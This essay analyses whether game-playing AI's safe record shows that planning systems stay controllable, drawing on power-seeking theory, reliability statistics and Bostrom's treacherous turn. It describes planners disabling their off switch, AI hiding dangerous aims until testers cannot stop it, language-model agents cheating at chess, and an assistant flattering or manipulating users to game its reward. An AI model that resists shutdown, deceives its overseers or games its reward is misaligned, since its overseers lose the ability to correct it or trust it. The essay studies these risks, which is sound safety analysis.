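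In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), an uninterrupted run by the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points, while the detour takes 12 steps and earns 38. Even if an interrupted run scored zero, with no penalty, the direct route would average only 21 points, so a program that maximizes its score presses the button.

This task is trivial compared with chess, but it gives the program a reason to interfere with its off switch, which chess does not. A chess program's moves cannot affect the switch, however well it plays.

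### Instrumental goals on the board

Within their games, planning systems pursue instrumental goals. A chess engine normally protects its queen and keeps its pieces mobile, although neither counts toward the result. Older versions of Stockfish used a hand-written formula that awarded points for both, while AlphaZero learned through self-play what helps it win.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) explains mathematically why keeping options open is so often useful. If the left path at a fork leads to one final state and the right path leads to a choice of two, there are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states. In four of them the highest reward is on the right, so going right is best for most of these reward functions, even though nobody gave the program a preference for having options.

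They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In simplified notation, the power of a state s is

(1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most total reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and the average is over many reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can either stay put or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

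The theorem about keeping options open has several conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and actions, and the agent can observe it completely.
- The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning that it always makes the best possible choice.
- The larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, so that relabeling states turns every future in the smaller set into one in the larger set.
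- "Most" refers to reshuffling. For any reward function, if we assign the same rewards to the states in every possible way, at least as many versions favor the larger set as favor the smaller one.

Even under similar conditions, gaining power is not always the best choice. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an action leading to a state with a power of 2/3 is twice as likely to be optimal as one leading to a state with a power of 3/4.

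They use Pac-Man as their example from games and apply a related result about long-run average reward. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays in a single "game over" state. A surviving player can still reach thousands of other states, so for most reward functions it is best not to die immediately.

The paper does not discuss chess, and its theorem does not prove that an engine should keep its queen. Chess is finite and fully visible, but engines do not play perfectly, and the positions available without a queen are not a relabeled subset of those available with one. More importantly, we know the objective in chess. An engine will give up its queen if its search finds that this leads to checkmate, just as AlphaGo let Lee capture a group of its stones in game 5 and still won.

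Still, Omohundro's reasoning applies within the game. An engine protects its queen and its mobility because they help it win, and it avoids checkmate, the closest thing in chess to being shut down. These instrumental goals don't extend beyond the game because the engine's environment model and action set cover only the game.

### What the theorem says about one particular program

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such results reveal much about any particular AI, because an agent pursues its own objective, not reshuffled versions of it. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street far more than robbing her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but this does not mean that he could easily have become one. Likewise, counting the reward functions that would lead a program to resist shutdown does not show how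 likely developers are to create one of them.

Thorstad also describes a problem with counting options. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can only do things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Either this is an easy way to make AI safe, or a sensible agent would treat all these states as much the same, in which case counting them is a poor guide to its behavior.

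Thorstad's third objection is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. This is a good reason to doubt that every intelligent agent would seize power, but it does not explain why chess engines are harmless. An engine has no competing values to restrain it, and nothing outside the game can lower its score.

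Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and say that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner has since written on his website, TurnTrout, that the focus on optimal policies is misleading for thinking about AI alignment. A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extends the argument to systems that do not choose optimally. This removes one condition that real engines fail to meet, but a chess engine still has no action that affects its off switch.

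*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) shows why an agent might take resources even from places it has no stake in. In the paper's model, an agent acts in several separate regions and can use resources from one region in another. It therefore has a reason to take resources from a region it is indifferent to whenever they are easy to obtain and would help elsewhere. For the same reason, an agent that is indifferent to people could still take resources they need.

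A chess engine's objective gives no weight to anything outside the game, but on this argument, that alone would not stop it from taking more computing power. It takes none because it can only choose moves. Stockfish comes closest, since it searches longer when its evaluation is falling, but programmers wrote that rule and the search did not discover that extra time would help.

### Does a chess engine have a goal?

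Jan Broersen, an AI researcher who led the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, rejects Omohundro's prediction for engines altogether. In *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a post on the project's blog, he argues that people have the goal of winning, while the program only carries out a procedure for searching a space that they defined. He accepts that it can be useful to talk as if the program had goals, but says those goals have meaning only within that space. In his view, more computing power could not lead a chess program to pursue its goal outside chess, where the goal is undefined.

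Broersen is right about Stockfish, and his argument also explains why a barrier outside a system's environment model differs from one inside it. A search can look for ways around a restriction only if the model includes it. Omohundro's expectation that an intelligent system will treat any restriction as a problem to solve therefore doesn't apply to a search whose model leaves the restriction out.

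Broersen concedes, however, that if a program's search space includes actions outside the game, we should expect it to find the tactics Omohundro describes. He says that if people teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, they should not be surprised when it kills its opponent. Omohundro assumes his robot has this wider search space, so he and Broersen disagree less about what such a robot would do than about whether the argument applies to ordinary chess programs.

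The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* describes what a program might do if it were really trying to win, such as seeking out more games, baiting weak opponents into mistakes, or responding when an opponent makes an illegal move. Chess programs do none of these things, and the author argues that training gives them no reason to. Many possible objectives favor the same legal moves as "win" but would favor different actions in the wider world. Training on chess cannot favor one of these objectives over another, and any part of the network devoted to the outside world would be wasted.

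The argument works better for a trained network than for a search. The author also points out that a program receives no reward after training, but when Stockfish searches, it compares positions by how likely they are to lead to a win. In that limited sense, it is trying to win during every game. The author's point about extending the goal is stronger. We can't tell from how an engine plays what it would do with actions it has never had.

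A member of MIRI's staff replied that chess systems are safe because they have "a very small action space", not because they lack goals. If a system has few possible outputs, people can list them all in advance and check whether any is dangerous. A chess move can be specified by a starting square and a different destination square, which gives only 4,032 combinations, plus a few more for pawn promotions. Nobody could make a similar list for a system that writes text or code.

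The staff member had also never heard anyone at MIRI say that enough optimization would make a chess program dangerous. According to this reply, MIRI uses chess to show that machines can outperform people at thinking and can pursue one aim over a long game.

Checking the list of a program's possible outputs is a good safeguard, but the check should also cover whatever carries them out. In Moscow, a chess program chose an ordinary move, and the robot arm that carried it out broke a boy's finger. A short list can also include a dangerous output, since adding "disable the switch" to a chess engine's list makes it only one item longer. The benefit of a short list is that someone can notice the dangerous item and remove it.

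The post's author replied that how narrow the training is matters more than the number of outputs. A language model trained to play chess might become good at it without wanting to win at anything else. This would be reassuring if true, but it is a prediction about training. Stockfish's harmlessness cannot confirm it, because Stockfish has no opportunity to pursue a wider goal.

### Habit and look-ahead in AlphaGo

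The off-switch calculation assumes a program that compares every available action and picks the best. AlphaGo only partly fits this assumption, because its search concentrates on moves that its policy network learned to favor in training.

Training on expert games could delay the discovery of the switch. Suppose AlphaGo has the extra action of disabling the switch and an environment model that includes the switch, but its policy network gives the action a probability of only 1 in 10,000 because no expert game contains anything like it. The other moves are worth 0.855. If c is 1 in AlphaGo's selection formula and untried moves have an average value of zero, the search would not try disabling the switch until it had completed about 73 million look-aheads. At AlphaZero's speed of 60,000 positions per second, that would take about 20 minutes for a single move.

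But once the search tried the action, it would find a value of 0.94 and begin to favor it. If this happened even occasionally while the program trained as AlphaGo Zero did, the network would learn to suggest the action more often, and disabling the switch could become a habit. A program that is only partly a maximizer may therefore take longer to start interfering with its switch, but training could remove that protection.

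### A test that could separate these views

Ordinary games cannot settle the dispute, because everyone involved would now expect Stockfish to just play chess. A better test would use a program like MuZero, which learns a model of its environment but has no language model, because the agents that cheated at chess had already learned about computers from text.

The researchers would first let the program learn, without any score, that a button and a lever each prevent someone from interrupting a game. They would then train it to win games in which interruptions count as losses and only the button is available. Finally, they would replace the button with the lever. The program would have learned what the lever does, but would never have received a reward for using it.

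If the program used the lever at the first opportunity, "trying to win" would describe its behavior well even beyond the actions that training had rewarded. This would count against the forum post's claim that nothing in training would extend the aim beyond those actions. If the program ignored the lever until further training rewarded using it, the post's explanation would be more plausible. The researchers would have to repeat the test with different devices and without any interruptions, to check that the program doesn't just pull any lever it finds.

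The test would not settle whether Broersen or the MIRI staff member is right, because both could accept that a program may protect itself once its search includes the means to do so, and both regard ordinary chess programs as safe. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "goal", and it makes little difference to someone deciding whether to give a planner access to its own off switch.

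## How much years without an accident can prove

Safety engineers often have to judge a machine that has never had an accident. They have methods for working out how much a clean record shows about its safety, and the same methods apply to a chess engine or a poker program.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a program has the same probability p of a certain failure in every trial, and that the result of one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through n trials without the failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible, set this chance to 5%:

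(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. This shortcut is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet had a serious complication with a procedure. After 100 operations without one, a surgeon can exclude a risk much above 3%, but a risk of 2% is still quite possible.

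Pluribus played 10,000 hands in its main experiment, and nobody has reported a loss of control in any of them. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 3/10,000, or about one hand in 3,300, which would allow about 300 failures in a million hands. If the true rate were one hand in 10,000, Pluribus would still have had a 37% chance of finishing the experiment without a failure.

The bound applies only to hands like those in the experiment, where the same version of the program played against professionals and each player had 10,000 chips. It also depends on what counts as a trial. For the risk that Pluribus might not stop when told to, the trials are the attempts to stop it, and most hands included no such attempt. The table assumes, for illustration, that the developers shut the program down once on each of the 12 days.

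| Question | Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Will something go wrong in the next hand? | 10,000 hands | 0.03% |
| Will the program fail to shut down next time? | 12 shutdowns (assumed) | 22% |
| Will the next program of this kind be uncontrollable? | 1 program | 95% |

The last two rows use the exact formula, because the rule of three is accurate only above about 30 trials. The same 12 days of poker give good evidence on the first question but almost none on the last.

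### Why testing cannot show that a failure is very rare

Some systems have to be far more reliable than 10,000 trials could show. A common requirement for critical equipment on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because at exactly that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But by the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement would take three billion hours, or over 340,000 years, without a failure.

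Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They worked out how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight.

| Copies tested at once | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
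| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They make an exception for slow systems that people can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day in use and testers can run ten a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. Game-playing programs are closer to this case than flight controls are, because copies can play each other at high speed. The rule of three would put the rate of any failure that never occurred in KataGo's 95 million training games below about one in 32 million games.

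However, fast testing creates its own doubts. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the subject after 20 years and found their basic message still valid. They note that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests possible, but that the main doubts are then about the test setup and how to decide what counts as a failure. In KataGo's self-play, for example, a game lost through a serious blunder looked like any other loss.

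The 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini also contains a simple rule about the future. If an observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time T without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

T / (T + t)

A program that has run for ten years without an accident therefore has an even chance of another ten, and a 10% chance of another 90. To be much more confident, the observer needs another reason to trust the program. In one of their examples, a person who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only 1,000, has to more or less believe before the test begins that the program can run that long.

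In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini distinguish evidence that a failure is rare from evidence that the fault is absent. We have the second kind for the chess engine Stockfish, because anyone who reads its code can see that its search never compares obeying the `stop` command with continuing. This evidence that a motive to resist is absent supports a far stronger conclusion than any number of games could. But it applies only to Stockfish's code, so a planner with different code needs its own inspection.

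### Proven in use

Engineers have formal rules for relying on a good record. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that runs continuously, SIL 1 allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours and SIL 4 less than one per 100 million. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) calculate in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that showing a system meets these limits with 95% confidence takes 300,000 hours without a failure for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4.

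The standard lets engineers use a component developed outside its rules if the component is "proven in use." The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the requirements very demanding and lists the minimum evidence. Stockfish would not qualify, even though it has one of the best public records of any game-playing program.

| Evidence required | Stockfish |
|---|---|
| Formal collection of failure data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones | The developers publish bug fixes but don't classify them by danger |
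| Recorded hours of use | Nobody counts the hours for downloaded copies |
| Records of software versions | Complete and public |
| A new application that is clearly comparable to the old one | True of more chess, but not of a factory or a power grid |

The standard is particularly strict about the last item. According to the equipment maker Omron, it requires the previous conditions of use to be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close, with analysis and testing if they differ at all. Ladkin and Littlewood go further, saying the statistics hold only if the program will receive inputs with exactly the same frequencies as before.

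Even a small difference between past and new use can matter. Some industrial software, for example, has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. If this combination never occurred in past use but occasionally occurs in a new plant, the software will fail there despite its perfect record. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals at all, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

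The standard has restricted how far engineers can rely on past use, even when the evidence is good. A supplement from the standard's publisher, the IEC (2016), covers claims based on past use of existing software only at SIL 1 and SIL 2. In the third edition, the IEC extends the supplement's requirements to SIL 3 and SIL 4. It also revises the guidance on "proven in use". Voting on the part that contains this guidance closed on November 13, 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

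### Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than 40 seconds after its main engine started. Its guidance units ran software that had worked well on an earlier rocket, Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces what happened:

1. One routine aligned the guidance sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that the crew on the ground could quickly resume a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the developers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.
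2. The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which can hold nothing larger than 32,767.
3. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number became too large for the format.
4. The developers had found seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four of them. They left this one unprotected because they believed it had a large safety margin. The error shut down the backup guidance unit, and the active unit shut down for the same reason a twentieth of a second later.
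5. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the force of the air tore the rocket apart.

The backup was useless because it ran the same software. Butler and Finelli had warned about a subtler form of this mistake, in which engineers assume that separately written programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. The true rate might be once in 10 million hours, and a century of testing would probably not reveal the difference.

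Nobody had tested the guidance unit with Ariane 5's planned trajectory. The Inquiry Board found that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. It also found "a definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. The Board recommended treating software as faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

Ariane 4 had a good record with this software because its trajectory kept the number within the limit, not because of luck. Another hundred flights would probably have gone just as well without revealing the fault. Similarly, another billion ordinary chess games would reveal nothing about an engine that could predict a shutdown and prevent it.

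### What the record can distinguish

A clean record counts for one explanation over another only if the two make different predictions about it. Consider three hypotheses about planning systems that play at a superhuman level:

- **Controllable by nature:** planning systems do not resist control, whatever they can do.
- **Controllable when narrow:** they are controllable only if their actions and environment models are narrow.
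- **Always resistant:** any strong planner resists control.

Bayes' rule updates the belief in each hypothesis by multiplying it by the probability of the record under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 100%. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Hypothesis | Belief before | Probability of a clean record | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
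| Controllable by nature | 33.3% | 0.95 | 0.317 | 49.5% |
| Controllable when narrow | 33.3% | 0.95 | 0.317 | 49.5% |
| Always resistant | 33.3% | 0.02 | 0.007 | 1.0% |

The record nearly rules out the "always resistant" hypothesis, since a strong planner that always resisted control should have done so at some point in decades of chess. It doesn't favor either of the other two hypotheses, because both predict that systems with narrow actions and models, such as Stockfish, AlphaGo, Pluribus and KataGo, won't resist control.

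The same is true for other starting beliefs. A person who begins with 10% on "controllable by nature," 80% on "controllable when narrow" and 10% on "always resistant" ends with about 11%, 89% and 0.2%. This person thought the second explanation was eight times as likely as the first before seeing the record, and still does.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, which discusses how to estimate the risk of something that has never happened, recommends including everything one knows from the start. Starting with no opinion may seem fairer, but the paper warns that different ways of representing "no opinion" can give conflicting advice. For game-playing programs, that knowledge includes how they work. The off-switch calculation for a chess engine is therefore a reason to favor "controllable when narrow" before looking at the record.

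The record's evidence against "always resistant" is its main result, but it is also less impressive than the table suggests, because hardly anyone defends that hypothesis in this form. Even Omohundro's prediction about a chess robot does not apply to programs like Stockfish.

Observing one planner with broad actions and a broad model could do more to distinguish "controllable by nature" from "controllable when narrow" than all the chess games ever played. Suppose such a system has a 30% chance of years without an incident under "controllable when narrow", and the probabilities under the other two hypotheses stay as they are in the table. Starting from the beliefs in the last column, years without an incident would raise the probability of "controllable by nature" to 76%. If the system instead resisted control, that probability would fall to about 6%.

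Cicero and the language-model agents that cheated at chess come closest to such a test. Their deception and cheating slightly support "controllable when narrow," but none of them is known to have resisted being switched off, and the behavior may be due more to their language models than to their wider range of actions.

### Missing reports and repeated games

The calculation assumes a clean record, but Ladkin and Littlewood also require that people detected and recorded every failure. Nobody has done this for game-playing programs. Stockfish's developers fix the bugs that someone reports, outside researchers uncovered Cicero's deceptions, and the Moscow robot's 15 years without a reported accident don't show whether it had near misses.

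If people record only a fraction q of failures, the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(q × n). For Pluribus, if the developers would have noticed only one failure in ten, the bound rises from about one hand in 3,300 to about one in 330.

How much the lack of formal records matters depends on the failure. If a chess program had resisted a user's attempt to close it, the user would probably have told someone, and the story would have spread. The absence of such stories is therefore reasonable evidence that this has not happened. Less noticeable failures, such as a search that runs past its time limit or a misleading message, can easily go unreported.

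A more serious weakness is that the games are not independent tests of control. Every copy of a software version has the same faults, and a fault appears whenever the right conditions arise. If a million users type `stop`, they run the same few lines of code a million times, and after the first few thousand, further repetitions add very little evidence unless the circumstances change. Similarly, if 10,000 games each followed one of 100 patterns, the rule of three should use 100 trials, and the bound would be 3% instead of 0.03%.

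For predictions about a new planning system, the number of different designs matters more than the number of games. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a rule for this. If a method has succeeded in all n of its uses and we know nothing else about it, the expected chance that it will succeed next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

With ten controllable game-playing programs, the rule gives an 11/12, or 92%, chance that the next system will be controllable too. An 8% chance of losing control would be far too high for a system that could do serious harm. The rule also assumes that the next system is as similar to the first ten as they were to one another. Littlewood and Strigini think this assumption is likely to be false for most new software, and they know of no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. The ten programs are also not separate successes, since AlphaZero, MuZero and KataGo all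 descend from AlphaGo.

### Bostrom's warning

Besides the record coming from narrow systems, there is a second difficulty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that good behavior may stop being reassuring as systems become more capable. In an excerpt titled *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines decades in which driverless trucks and military drones sometimes cause accidents through bad judgment. Engineers make them smarter and the accidents become rarer, so people conclude from real data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in isolation, see it behave better and better, and release it, with disastrous results.

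Bostrom argues that greater intelligence can make a weak system safer, because such a system does harm mainly through mistakes. Once a system is strong, greater intelligence can make it more dangerous if its goals conflict with ours, because it pursues them more effectively. He calls the change from one effect to the other a "treacherous turn" and describes two ways it could happen.

A weak system may behave well for strategic reasons. It works out that people will shut it down or change it if it misbehaves, so it cooperates until they can no longer stop it. A system can also behave well without pretense, at least at first. If its goal is to make its sponsor happy, it can do this only by being helpful while it is weak. Once it is capable enough, it finds that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

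In the electrode example, as with Ariane 5, the fault was there all along, but the old conditions kept it from showing. Strategic cooperation is a separate problem, because the system itself would be producing the clean record. Stockfish cannot cooperate strategically, since it has no model of its users, but a more capable planner could, and its record would then be misleading.

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher objects that this reasoning may prove too much. He compares it to the philosopher David Hume's point that past sunrises do not prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume was right in a sense, but nobody could live by that standard. If good behavior in tests never counts as evidence of safety, then for all we know a self-driving car is already waiting for a chance to do harm. Danaher thinks this may show that the idea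 of a treacherous turn is absurd, or, if Bostrom is right, that people should perhaps stop all AI research now. He does not choose between the two conclusions.

Good behavior is evidence of safety to the extent that a dangerous system would have behaved differently. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a safe one always passes a certain test.

| Chance that a dangerous system fails the test | Belief that the system is safe after it passes |
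|---|---|
| 90% | 91% |
| 30% | 59% |
| 0% | 50% |

Bostrom's warning applies in full only in the last row, where a dangerous system never reveals that it is dangerous. Such a system has to predict how its testers will react, have some reason to care about what happens after the test, and conceal its plans without a mistake. A chess engine can do none of this, so we can take its behavior at face value. People can also check for these abilities by examining a system's model and training, without relying on its good behavior.

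There is also reason to think that most systems with some of these abilities would fall short of perfect concealment. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, argues this in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview published by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020). If AI improves gradually, he expects people to see minor deception before extreme deception, and non-catastrophic failures before systems are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The agents that cheated at chess fit this expectation, since o1-preview wrote down its reasoning where the researchers could read it.

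Garfinkel's argument depends on gradual progress and on people looking for the right kind of failure. Bostrom's story also contains plenty of early accidents, but they are errors of judgment, and fixing them makes everyone more confident. Early cases of deception would be a more useful warning. Even then, developers might respond by training the system until it passes the test it failed. This could remove the cause of the deception or only the signs of it, and developers couldn't find out which by running the same test again.

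## Whether newer planning systems keep the features that made game players controllable

The argument for controllability also depends on its third premise, that a new planning system resembles the game players in the respects that matter for control. Those programs were easy to control because most of them had a small action set, fixed and known rules, a model of the environment that left out their operators, a clear win condition, short episodes, and outputs that people could check or that could do little damage.

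Developers who want to build general planners have a reason to give up some of these features. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) says that programs such as AlphaZero never got beyond "closed problems with singular, precisely defined rewards." Being confined to such problems kept the programs harmless, but Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error to earn a reward), want agents that keep learning while they act in the real world.

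### Three projects

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he wants to build a superintelligence that never stops learning and "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge." The company raised $1.1 billion in April, the largest seed round (a startup's first major investment) in European history. The deal valued it at $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026). *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it still had no product in June.

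Ineffable calls its planned system a superlearner. Huang and Lin, two of its investors, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it will use no human data and will learn from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it." This suggests training in simulation, and Fast AI Jobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes* (2026) lists a job with that title at the company. Huang and Lin point to Go, where DeepMind's program went from an Elo rating of about 3,700 to over 5,000 after the team stopped using human games. But Go has exact rules, and every finished game has a result. For a program meant to discover physics or invent medicines, someone has to build a suitable world and decide what counts as success.

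Neither the investors' article nor the announcement by Google Cloud (2026), which will supply computing power to the company, makes any claim about safety or control. The announcement quotes Silver's hope of making "first contact" with superintelligence. Silver's paper with Sutton, written before the company existed, does discuss how people might correct such a system.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, describes its future systems as "controllable and safe." It says they will learn world models from cameras and other sensors and plan actions "subject to safety guardrails." The intended uses include industrial control, robotics and healthcare. In slides from April, LeCun (2026) adds that the systems should understand any environment, including living things, and accomplish new tasks without prior training.

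DeepMind's Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap presented in 2025, works so far only in the video game Minecraft. The program learned a model of the game from recordings, including human play, and then practiced inside that model without playing the real game. It was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft after training only on recordings. Collecting them takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and the program succeeded in fewer than one in a hundred attempts. When it plays, a trained network picks each action without searching ahead, so it plans only implicitly.

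Its developers give safety as a reason for this kind of training, because a robot that learns by trial and error in the real world can cause damage. This precaution is sensible during training, but it doesn't make the finished robot easier to stop or correct.

### Which features remain

The last column of the table covers the agents that Silver and Sutton propose. Ineffable may build something different, so the table lists it separately.

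| Feature | Dreamer 4 | AMI Labs | Ineffable | Silver and Sutton's agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small action set | Kept: mouse and keyboard in one game | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Lost: can run code and operate equipment |
| Fixed, known rules | Partly kept: the game has fixed rules, but the program learns its own model of them | Lost: model learned from sensors | Not disclosed | Lost: the model keeps changing |
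| No operator in the model | Kept | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Lost: the model predicts the user |
| Clear win condition | Kept: collect certain items | Partly kept: a task plus guardrails | Not disclosed | Lost: the reward changes with feedback |
| Short episodes | Kept: one session of play | Probably lost: persistent memory and long plans | Lost: endless learning | Lost: months or years |
| Checkable outputs | Kept: people can watch it play | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Partly kept: users judge the results |

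Dreamer 4 keeps the most of these features, but whether its small action set limits harm depends on what people connect it to. Its mouse and keyboard actions can do little harm when they control only Minecraft, but on an ordinary computer they could send email or delete files. Silver and Sutton welcome agents that use a computer through the interface people use, and also want agents to operate telescopes and laboratory robots.

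Giving a planner the rules matters because a model that has to learn them can get them wrong. AMI Labs trains its models to predict an abstract summary of what the sensors will show, leaving out unpredictable details. MuZero's model was also abstract, but its developers supplied a list of legal moves, and no such list exists for a hospital or a factory floor.

A game player can't plan to avoid being switched off because its model leaves out the operator and none of its actions affect the switch. Adding the operator to the model removes the first barrier. Silver and Sutton describe a health assistant that predicts how a recommendation will affect the user's heart rate, sleep and future conversation with the assistant. Such a model could also predict that the user is about to switch the assistant off. The second barrier also disappears if the assistant can talk the user out of it.

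Longer episodes increase what a planner can lose from an interruption. A chess engine can lose at most one game, but an agent that earns one point a day towards a year-long goal would lose 355 points if it were switched off after ten days. Its search may therefore favor a plan that gives up several points to prevent the shutdown. Silver and Sutton want agents to accept short-term losses of this kind when they lead to long-term success, although their examples are goals such as learning a language.

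Whether people can check the outputs depends on the field. They could check a superlearner's mathematical proofs in Lean, as they did AlphaProof's. Huang and Lin also hope for medicines and computers "we don't yet have the vocabulary to describe." People would have to run long tests on these, and might not understand why the designs work.

Ineffable could keep its system in a simulated world, where its actions would be as confined as AlphaGo's were during self-play. That protection would end when someone connected the system to real equipment or acted on its advice. Under the "proven in use" rules for industrial software, years of good behavior in the simulation would count toward showing that the new use was safe only if the conditions were similar enough.

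### Rewards that users can correct

Developers usually train language models on ratings from people who judge an answer without seeing its consequences. Silver and Sutton think this limits a program to ideas that its raters can recognize as good. They prefer grounded rewards, which come from measurements of what happened. For example, a cooking assistant would earn its reward when the user enjoyed the cake, without an expert having to approve the recipe first.

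No single measurement captures what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward with two levels. A neural network takes in the user's goal, such as "improve my fitness", and combines measurements like heart rate, sleep and steps into a number that the agent learns to increase. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and the developers' software uses these reports to adjust the network so that it produces better rewards. Silver and Sutton expect this to "identify and correct any misalignment" as it arises.

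"Welcome to the Era of Experience" also argues that if a program began to turn everything into paperclips, people's concern could prompt a change to its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. It adds that physical experiments take time, which would slow a program trying to improve itself. The paper acknowledges that agents acting alone for long periods leave people fewer chances to intervene, and it doesn't promise perfect alignment.

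In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful AI may well consist of reinforcement learning agents that have more in common with MuZero than with language models. But he disagrees with the proposed solution, and strenuously denies that anyone knows how to make such agents follow human commands or care about human welfare.

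A hypothetical fitness assistant illustrates the difficulty, because it can either tell its user that progress is slow or exaggerate the progress.

| What the assistant does | Improvement in fitness | User's reported satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly and suggests harder training | 8 | 6 |
| Exaggerates the progress | 3 | 9 |

Flattery doesn't lower a user's resting heart rate, so the measurements give the agent a reason to be honest. But the user's satisfaction determines how much each measurement counts, and flattery makes the user happier. If the user later notices that they are no fitter, their satisfaction will fall, which can correct the reward. This works for mistakes that the user notices in time. It can fail when the agent is good at keeping the user from noticing, and an agent whose model predicts the user's replies can search for ways to do that.

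The result also depends on how the agent values a future change to its reward. Suppose it currently earns reward for steps and predicts that a complaint will lead the software to reward sleep instead. It has a reason to prevent the complaint if it scores the future by today's reward. If it instead uses whichever reward will apply at the time, it has a reason to steer the user toward a reward that is easy to earn. Silver and Sutton note that human feedback could be the agent's overall objective, but then the agent benefits from anything that raises the feedback, including manipulation.

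Byrnes gives a more general reason for concern in *Foom & Doom 2*. Programmers write reward functions for such agents in code, which cannot simply refer to honesty or kindness as an instruction in English can. They have to define these qualities through events that a computer can measure. Byrnes also expects goal misgeneralization to cause problems.

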